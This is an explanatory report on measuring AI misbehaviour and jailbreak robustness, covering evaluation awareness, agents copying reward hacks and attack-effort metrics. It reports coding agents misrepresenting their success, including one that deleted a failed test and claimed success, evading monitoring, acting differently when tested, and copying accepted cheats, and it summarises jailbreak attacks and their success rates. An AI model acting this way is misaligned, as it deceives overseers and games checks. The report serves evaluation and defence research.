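Only developers have recent private conversations to replay. Outside researchers could use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error across three GPT-5 models was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own data. That error is smaller than one might expect, given that the conversations are two or three years old and 3% of those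 in OpenAI's sample contain only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a larger version of this test. They measured both the WildChat replies and the real ones with all of OpenAI's safeguards in place, so the rates describe the deployed system. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rates. But old chats contain very little that resembles an agent's work, and for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

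Public data do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four labs and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two sets of scores ranked them almost identically (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures. They also warn that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, might rate OpenAI's models too highly. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI.

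When agents are already in use, outsiders can sometimes count instances of misbehaviour in real sessions instead of simulating deployment. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the research organisation Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. These rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, most of which are much lower, because OpenAI's are per reply and a session contains many replies.

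### When the model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is best understood as a flaw in the test environment, because the evaluator wants to know F in the real environment but measures it in an artificial one, and the model can tell the two apart.

Most tests are very easy to tell apart from real use. Williams and colleagues looked for three signs of awareness in GPT-5.2, first in tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and then in real conversations:

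| Sign of awareness | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked directly, calls the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is in a test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee it ("metagaming") | 62–76% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Traditional capability tests were as recognisable as the alignment tests, mainly because of their format. Exam-style questions make a test easy to recognise, as does a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of the 5.38% were real users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

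A model that recognises a test may behave the same as it otherwise would, or it may behave better or worse. The usual worry is that models behave better when they think someone is watching. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes evidence for this from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. When researchers suppressed some internal features related to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

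Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling the agents they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose improved their performance when the description was right and worsened it when it was wrong, and these effects were large. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose also had the largest gaps, so some of these failures may come from agents trying to pass a different test from the one they were in.

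A newer Anthropic model did change its behaviour when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures. Still, a correction factor for this effect estimated on Fable 5.1 would have been badly wrong for Fable 5.2.

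Developers do not yet publish the information readers need to make such a correction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, Anthropic found internal signs that the model's awareness of being tested had influenced a choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

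OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, divides the company's methods into static evaluations for known risks, observation of models during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. It treats evaluation awareness as a standing limit of static evaluations and discusses it together with external validity (whether a result holds outside the test). It classes deployment simulation as observation, alongside the monitoring of real use.

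### The measurement trap

A broader objection is that better tests can't solve this problem, because those who measure AI systems work under the same pressures as those who build them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, starts from economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know which number they will be judged by, they work on improving that number. Developers compete on benchmarks and train models that score well on them, so the scores become less and less informative about real use.

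The essay's best example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI developer could do the same on purpose. But a model could also learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without any engineer intending it, which makes the problem harder to find and to blame on anyone.

In most safety tests the model's weights stay fixed, and the model adapts later, when the developer trains the next version. This delay gives evaluators time to replace a test before it becomes useless. The essay overstates its case when it describes models as adapting during testing.

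Replayed traffic partly addresses the objection. Users keep supplying new conversations, so there is no fixed list of questions to train for, and the replies show few signs that the model has noticed a test. The forecast can also be compared with what happens after release, and the one for calculator hacking turned out to be wrong. This comparison is one of the regular checks the essay recommends on whether a measure still tracks what it should.

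This check has a large flaw, however, because the same AI judge produces both the forecast and the "real" rate. If that judge misses half the fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast will look perfect even though both numbers are half of what they should be. OpenAI also chose the categories, wrote the judge's instructions, holds the conversations and decides what to publish. The essay recommends using several evaluators with different incentives and setting expiry dates for benchmarks that nobody has revalidated. WildChat makes it easier to involve several evaluators for ordinary chats, but not yet for agents.

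### Agents that copy each other

In a replay, one model receives a realistic past and writes one reply, so the method doesn't show what happens when many new agents work together and read each other's output. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, looking at *reward hacking*, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. The only way to pass it was a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

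When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a team of 16, about one agent would cheat at the 7% rate. If the other 15 then saw that cheat accepted, about 14 of them would cheat too. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that agents act independently, so it can't describe such a team.

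An accepted cheat might give other agents permission to cheat or show them how to pass, and Vaid's results suggest it does both. When Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had since withdrawn the approval, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval matters, but most agents still copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Even after a safety team catches a cheat, other agents may still copy it if they can read it.

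Cheating sometimes carried over to the next task. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Nothing was labelled "accepted", but cheating on the first problem still grew from 11% of agents to 30% within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

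Warnings from honest agents helped if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning that named the fault and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These percentages probably won't carry over to ordinary teams of agents, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and few real jobs make honest success impossible. But cheating has also spread among agents outside these experiments. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Eventually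 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported it.

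## Adversary: measuring safety by the attacker's effort

Replayed conversations include only the attackers who were among last month's users. To test a system against other attackers, an evaluator has to supply them, and the choice of attacker can largely determine the result. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran seven automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using 120 harmful goals. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals that a judge counted as met, was 45% for one attack and 98% for another. With a filter called NBF in place, the ASR ranged from 7.5% to 87%.

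A failure rate for ordinary use can be averaged over the mix of inputs that users send. Attackers pick inputs that are likely to cause a failure, so a "jailbreak rate" is only defined for a specified attacker.

### What to state about the attacker

Six attributes matter: the attacker's goal, access, knowledge of the defences, skill, budget, and ability to adapt after a failure.

Some goals take an attacker far more effort than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models. Its experts needed five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Effort also depends on access to the model. Davies reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Someone who holds the weights can switch off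 the safeguards, and the developer can't patch a copy on someone else's computer.

Testers often know more about the defences than a real attacker would. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, much of the company's internal red teaming used the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Four outside firms had less information, mainly feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. The outside firms' result alone would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

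The attacker's skill affects which threat a result applies to, because a safeguard that stops a novice may barely slow an expert. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and its "Critical" threshold concerns an expert pursuing a new one.

The budget sets how long the attacker can keep trying. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, a model passes only if it withstands all n attempts in the attacker's budget, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing n.

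That test also lets the attacker read each answer and change approach, which a fixed list of prompts does not. A fixed list may also favour one system for accidental reasons. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test uses prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models unsurprisingly score worse on it than Astra, as the company acknowledges.

### Minutes and tools

Even with all six attributes stated, an ASR may not show how much effort an attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an attack succeeds against one model on the first attempt and against another on the tenth, both models have an ASR of 100% with a budget of ten attempts. The paper proposes borrowing the *work factor* from computer security, where it means the computation an attacker needs to break a system.

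Safe buyers have long had a similar measure. UL, an American testing organisation, rates safes by how long they withstand an attack with listed tools. A TL-15 safe withstands 15 minutes of attack with common hand and power tools, and a TL-30 safe withstands 30 minutes with a slightly longer list. The TRTL-30 rating adds cutting torches to the list, and a TXTL-60 safe withstands 60 minutes of attack with tools, torches and explosives. UL counts only the time testers spend working on the safe.

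A jeweller can use a rating in this system by comparing its minutes with how long the police take to arrive, even though no rating means "burglar-proof". The rating doesn't cover a burglar who has bribed someone for the combination.

Unlike safety as a whole, effort has a proper unit, so fourteen hours of work is twice seven hours.

### Which unit for AI?

Attackers of AI systems can spend several different things, and each possible unit leaves something out:

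| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | Chances for the developer to notice the attack | Work on the attacker's own machines |
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) | Length of the exchanges and, roughly, the bill | Size of the model doing the processing |
| Computation | Work by every model in an automated attack | Human ingenuity and the risk of a ban |
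| Money | Anything the attacker can buy | Skill and access that aren't for sale |
| Expert hours | Human skill and persistence | Differences between experts, and work done by machines |

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, prefer to count queries because every call to the target gives its developer another chance to detect the attack. They score a failed attack as 0 and a successful one as

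1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the maximum allowed. Averaging the scores gives a discounted ASR, which they report alongside the ordinary one.

The discount can change which attack looks stronger. Against the model Mistral 7B, an attack called PAIR had an ASR of 31%, and PAP, which makes a single call, had 25%. After the discount, PAIR fell to 24.8% and PAP stayed at 25%. A penalty below about 0.19, instead of the 0.2 used, would have left PAIR ahead. PAIR also made all 20 permitted calls even after it had succeeded, so every success lost the full 20%, and the discounted score doesn't show how soon PAIR could have stopped.

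Tokens are easy to count but hard to compare across models. Ehghaghi and colleagues use a standard approximation for the computation a model needs to process text:

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Processing a thousand tokens takes about 1 trillion operations on a model with 0.5 billion parameters (weights) and 14 trillion on one with 7 billion. Counting operations instead of tokens accounts for this difference, and the count is the same on any chip. Multiplying it by a factor for the hardware gives an estimate of energy or money.

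A bounty can also put a price on an attack. In April, OpenAI promised $25,000 for the first prompt to get GPT-5.5 past all five of its biology safety questions, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Such a bounty shows whether anyone will find a prompt and hand it over for that amount, but not what finding it cost. A criminal might also value the prompt at far more than $25,000.

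No single unit of effort is adequate for every attacker. Queries are a suitable unit when the developer bans suspicious accounts, and computation is suitable when attacks are fully automated. Hours are the most natural unit for a human attacker, though AI is taking over more of the work.

### Risk as a curve over computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues give an attacker a list of harmful goals and a budget of λ attempts at each. For every budget they calculate two quantities:

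R(λ) = share of goals met within λ attempts

C(λ) = average computation spent per goal, stopping at the first success

Plotting R against C as the budget grows gives a *risk-compute curve*. To compare curves, one can pick a level of risk τ and read off the computation needed to reach it:

C@τ = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ τ

If the attack never reaches τ within the largest budget tested, the paper sets C@τ to infinity.

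Suppose an attacker has four goals and each attempt costs 10 units. The attacker meets one goal on the first attempt, one on the second and one on the fourth, and never meets the last. With a budget of two attempts per goal, R is 50% and the average cost is (10 + 20 + 20 + 20)/4 = 17.5 units, so C@50% is 17.5. With a budget of four attempts per goal, R is 75% and the average cost is 27.5 units.

The study covered ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, three attacks, and a budget of ten attempts at each of 200 goals. These are some of the results for GCG, an attack that needs the model's weights, and JailBroken, which doesn't. Computation is in trillions of operations per goal:

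| Model | GCG: computation to 50% risk | GCG: ASR | JailBroken: computation to 50% risk | JailBroken: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 36% | 21.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 | 67% | 24.5 | 83% |

Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest multiplies the computation an attacker needs by 20 for GCG but only by 2.8 for JailBroken. An attacker who can choose will pick JailBroken, so 2.8 is the more realistic measure of what the larger model gains. Extra safety training increased the computation needed for JailBroken by about 16% and greatly reduced it for GCG. For the model with extra training, the computation needed to reach 50% risk with JailBroken varied about fivefold by subject, from cybercrime at the low end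 to harassment at the high end.

Later training can undo earlier safety gains. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the Tulu 3 model at successive stages of its training. From the first stage after pretraining to the last, the computation needed for the JailBroken attack fell from 52.4 to 25.7 trillion operations, and its attack success rate rose from 50% to 90%.

The attacks take little effort in absolute terms. A full GCG run over the 200 goals took between three and ten hours on one graphics chip, or roughly one to three minutes per goal. Multiplying the effort by 20 won't deter anyone if the attack still takes only three minutes. The tested models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the tests left out the monitoring that protects commercial services.

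The paper also reports a summary called "average efficiency", which it defines as the area under the curve divided by the total computation. That formula gives the curve's average height, which has no unit, but the published values are in risk per trillion operations. The computation needed to reach a stated risk is easier to interpret.

### Cost per success

An attacker with many goals may care less about reaching 50% than about what each success costs. Miah and colleagues calculate this as

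cost per success = average effort per goal / ASR

The average includes effort spent on goals that the attacker never meets. In the invented example, each success takes an average of 17.5/0.5 = 35 units of effort with a budget of two attempts and 27.5/0.75 ≈ 36.7 with a budget of four. The larger budget brings one more success but slightly raises the average effort per success.

To see what a defence adds, they divide by the cost of attacking the same model without it:

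cost ratio = cost per success with the defence / cost per success without it

Their own defence, TRACE, trains a model to reason about where a conversation is heading before it answers. In one test with up to ten attempts per goal, TRACE raised the average number of attempts from 3.5 to 8.0 and cut the ASR from 90.8% to 38.3%. The attacker therefore needed about 3.9 attempts per success without TRACE and 20.9 with it, or 5.4 times as many. The average number of attempts alone understates the improvement, since it only slightly more than doubled.

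Across the seven attacks in the main test, TRACE's ratio ranged from 3.1 to 122. The 122 is imprecise because it depends on a very small count. That attack's ASR fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, which is two successes in 120 goals. One more success would have lowered the ratio to about 81, and one fewer would have raised it to about 244.

The seven ratios also measure different kinds of effort, since Miah and colleagues count conversation turns for some attacks and separate attempts or rounds of search for others. The unit cancels out within each ratio, but a 5-fold increase in turns may not burden an attacker as much as a 5-fold increase in rounds of search. The ratios also don't show the absolute amount of effort, and an attack that becomes 100 times harder can still take very little if it took almost none before.

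A defence can have a high ratio against one attack and a ratio close to 1 against another. The NBF filter made one attack take 31 times as much effort and another only 1.1 times as much. Its developers could truthfully advertise the 31-fold increase, but an attacker would use the other method.

### How long experts need

Expert time is the closest AI equivalent to the minutes in a safe's rating. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers searched each system for a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack that works across a range of malicious requests, in this case about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find one for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

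The improvement was uneven across systems and subjects. Some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and safeguards were often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). According to AISI, robustness depends mostly on how much a developer invests in its defences.

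In spring 2026, AISI researchers testing GPT-5.5 developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reports. The drop from seven hours to six doesn't show that defences got worse, because the earlier figure concerned biology and a different system, and AISI's experts may have become faster with practice.

Hours measure the effort needed to find an attack, which can be much greater than the effort needed to use it. If someone spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and then uses it for 1,000 requests, the search averages about 25 seconds per request. A successful jailbreak also doesn't guarantee harm. AISI measured whether the models complied, and a compliant answer may be wrong or too technical for a novice to follow.

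### The attacker nobody has tested

When testers break a system in seven hours, they show that the least effort needed to break it is at most seven hours. A defender needs to know that it is at least some amount. Failed tests don't establish this either, because even if testers fail after 100 hours, someone with a better idea might succeed in one.

Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted to the defence beat 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90%. The success rates reported from the original tests were close to zero. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not use such adaptive attacks, so their own estimates of the attacker's effort may be too high.

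Ratings for safes have the same weakness in principle. But every burglar has to drill again, whereas a jailbreak can be shared as text. AISI's ten-minute success relied on a publicly known vulnerability, so somebody else had already done most of the work. A system that takes seven hours to break today may take ten minutes once the method is public.

No measure of attacker effort can guarantee safety against a better attacker, but such measures are still useful as lower-confidence evidence. They are much better at exposing weak systems than at showing that a system is strong, because a single successful attack in ten minutes shows that a safeguard won't stop an expert. Confidence in a system should grow when several skilled teams, with generous access and different methods, all need a long time to break it.

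Effort figures also go out of date, so each one needs a date, a system version and a description of the attacker. Between May and August 2025, AISI probed OpenAI's systems, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tried again. OpenAI says this produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes. An earlier measurement of the time needed to break a system could be too low after a fix or too high after a new attack appears. For the same reason, Miah and colleagues recommend periodically auditing their defence against new attacks.

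The effort testers put in doesn't measure the effort an attacker would need. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It estimates 200,000 hours for Astra, but that covers only one part of the work and excludes the computation used by the attacking models. The company also says its newer attacking programs achieve more with the same computation. So the smaller number doesn't mean that OpenAI tested Astra less thoroughly, and neither number shows how long an outsider would need to find a single jailbreak.

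Renewing a figure requires looking for new attacks on the version that people actually use, as well as repeating old ones. OpenAI retested Astra against known jailbreaks and found no material regressions, but a developer can pass that check by fixing only the weaknesses it already knows about. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since replaced.

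## Number of interactions: how small probabilities accumulate

An attacker who fails can usually try again, and ordinary users have millions of interactions a day with a popular chatbot, any of which could go wrong. In F(n | B, E, A), n is the number of interactions. To use it, an evaluator has to define a single interaction and work out how the risk accumulates over many of them.

### What to count

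The same events can produce percentages that differ severalfold depending on whether they are counted per user or per message. When GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. These figures describe users, not model failures, but failure rates depend on the unit in the same way.

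To convert one figure into the other, we need to know how many messages people send and how the signs are spread among users. Suppose every user sent 70 messages a week. If each message independently had a 0.01% chance of showing signs, about 0.7% of users would show them in a week, which is ten times the published figure. To match both published figures, each affected user would have to send about ten messages with signs that week, on average.

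| Unit | Suitable for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Message or reply | Harm contained in a single answer | Makes the risk of a long conversation look small |
| Conversation | Harm that builds up over several turns | Depends on how long conversations are |
| Task | Agents | One task may take two actions, another 500 |
| User per week | Harm to individuals | Heavy users face more risk than the average |
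| Day | Planning for incidents | Rises with traffic even if the system stays the same |

Mistaking a failure rate per completion for a rate per task can make a system look far safer than it is. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. If every task took 200 completions, up to 2% of tasks could include such an attempt.

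### The accumulation formula

When a system fails with probability p in each interaction and no interaction affects another, the chance of at least one failure is, as before,

F(n | B, E, A) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure rate p | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
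| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

If each interaction has a probability p of failure, the chance F of at least one failure in n interactions is roughly n × p while n × p is much smaller than 1, so doubling the number of interactions roughly doubles the risk. When n reaches 1/p, F is about 63%, because the chance of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e^(−np) for small p. A service with a million conversations a day and a failure rate of one in a million therefore has a 63% chance of at least one failure on a given day, and a 99.9% chance in a week.

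The failure rate may also change from one interaction to the next. If pᵢ is the chance of failure in interaction i, given that nothing has gone wrong before it, then

F = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This version is exact and doesn't require independence. It suits long conversations, where ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. Suppose a chatbot has a 0.1% chance of failing at each of the first ten messages and a 2% chance at each of the next ten. The failure rate is then 1% for ten-message conversations and 19% for twenty-message conversations. An evaluator who tests only ten-message conversations might double the 1% and expect a rate of 2% for the longer ones.

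### Why an average misleads

Some harmful requests are much more likely to succeed than others, and an average success rate doesn't show this. Imagine a test with ten harmful requests. One gets a harmful answer 90% of the time and the other nine never do, so the average single-attempt success rate, ASR@1, is 9%. An attacker who tries each request ten times will almost certainly succeed with the first and fail with the rest, for an ASR@10 of 10%. If all ten requests had a 9% chance per attempt, ASR@1 would still be 9%, but ASR@10 would be 61%.

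Using the average rate in the accumulation formula overstates ASR@N whenever risks differ across requests and N is more than one. The easy requests succeed early, so the requests left for later attempts are harder than average.

The 61% is the chance that at least one of ten attackers succeeds if each picks one of the ten requests at random and tries it once. The average rate is therefore useful for mixed traffic, while ASR@N is the better measure for an attacker who keeps pursuing one goal.

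Measurements of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, show the effect. The security firm Gray Swan tested it with strong prompt injection attacks, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates:

| Attempts | Measured | Expected if every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

Single attacks on its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The chance that at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently carried the same 17.8% risk, the chance without safeguards would have been practically 100%.

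### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe unequal risk mathematically. Each harmful request has its own chance θ of succeeding per attempt, and across requests θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

density of θ ∝ θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, and a large β means that few requests succeed nearly every time. The average of θ is α/(α + β).

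With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which the paper uses in simulations, the average success rate is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, but the median request succeeds only about 4% of the time. About 30% of requests succeed less than 1% of the time, and about 8% succeed more than 30% of the time.

A request with success chance θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta curve gives the share of requests that survive, and for large N the result simplifies to

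ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The share of requests that haven't succeeded shrinks as a power of the number of attempts, and α sets how fast. In the example, Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69 and 10^(−0.4) is about 0.4, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts this share to about 40% of its previous value.

The formula is inaccurate for small N. For a single attempt it gives −69%, which is impossible. Feng and colleagues correct this by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2. For ten attempts that is 10 + 4 − 0.3 = 13.7, so

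ASR@10 ≈ 1 − 1.69 × 13.7^(−0.4) ≈ 41%

Without the correction the answer would be 33%. The table compares the Beta model with equal risk at the same average:

| Attempts per request | Equal risk | Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The slowdown also shows in the chance that the next attempt works after N failures on the same request. In the Beta model this chance is α/(α + β + N). It falls from 9% at the start to 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after 100, because a request that has failed 100 times is probably one of the hard ones.

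A larger α makes the survivors disappear faster. One passage of the paper has this backwards, but the formula leaves no doubt.

The model also assumes that every request will eventually succeed, so ASR approaches 100% by assumption, not as a finding. Feng and colleagues extend the model to cover requests that never succeed, for instance because a filter always blocks them. If these make up a share π of all requests, ASR@N levels off at 1 − π.

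### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

An evaluator applies the model by trying each request a limited number of times, counting the successes and finding the α and β that make those counts most likely. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of fit to predict how often a language model succeeds at least once in k attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested their predictions on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. They made 10,000 real attempts per request in each, so they knew the true ASR@1000. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request and predicted ASR@1000 from them with

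ASR@1000 ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@100) × (100/1000)^α

This starts from the measured result at 100 attempts and uses the fitted α only to extend it. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the errors in its results table average 1.66.)

The baseline treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. A request that succeeds 0.2% of the time has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and the baseline then estimates its success rate as zero. Over 1,000 attempts, the same request has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. In one combination, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%, while the baseline predicted 77.2% and the Beta model predicted 89.4%.

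The Beta curve passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. The predictions remained fairly accurate in the other three, with errors of 0.5, 2.3 and 6.1 points. All the requests came from one benchmark, and neither model was a leading one in 2026. A fitted α also can't be reused when the set of requests, the attack, the model or the judge changes.

Evaluators with a fixed number of attempts can often estimate α more precisely by testing more requests, with fewer attempts at each, because α depends on how requests differ. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts and the same α = 0.4 and β = 4, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of α from 1,000 requests with ten attempts each.

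### Rankings that reverse

With a single attempt on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, which uses a model trained to write attacks, was more likely to succeed than an attack that randomly changes the letters of a request. By 15 attempts, the random attack had overtaken it.

The choice between models can reverse too. In this table, the single-attempt rates are the averages implied by the paper's fitted α and β, and the rates for 1,000 attempts are measured:

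| Attack and model | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 75% |
| Random changes on GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 93% |
| Random changes on Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 98% |

The ranking at 1,000 attempts is the reverse of the ranking at one. Someone choosing a model to withstand random changes would prefer Llama after a single-attempt test and GPT-4.1-mini after a 1,000-attempt test. With the paper's other judge, the two models are almost level at 1,000 attempts, at about 88%, but Llama still loses its large early advantage.

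### How far the curve can be trusted

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that α stays fixed as N grows. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on two small Qwen models, and compared the results with predictions from statistical models fitted on up to 100 attempts. The Beta model's estimate of the share of requests that survive every attempt was typically off by a factor of 1.7 for one Qwen model and 1.9 for the other. A model that used a log-normal distribution instead was off by a factor of about 1.2. The log-normal has fewer almost unbreakable requests than the Beta, so the share it predicts will survive falls faster at large N. This is consistent with what Feng and colleagues noticed in their results, where the remaining errors were more often underestimates of attack success than overestimates.

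On the smaller Qwen model, the two predictions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The Beta law therefore seems reasonable for the tenfold extrapolation that Feng and colleagues tested, but riskier for a hundredfold one. The end of any measured curve also depends on very few requests, and once all the others have succeeded, it shows only how many attempts the hardest request takes.

Judges' mistakes accumulate along with real failures. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies at random, then over 1,000 attempts it will record at least one success for 63% of the requests that never produce a harmful reply. When people checked a sample of the replies that Biroli's main judge had flagged on one model, they considered only 14% harmful. An ASR@1000 near 100% may therefore partly reflect the judge's mistakes, so someone should check the flagged replies.

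### Attempts that depend on each other

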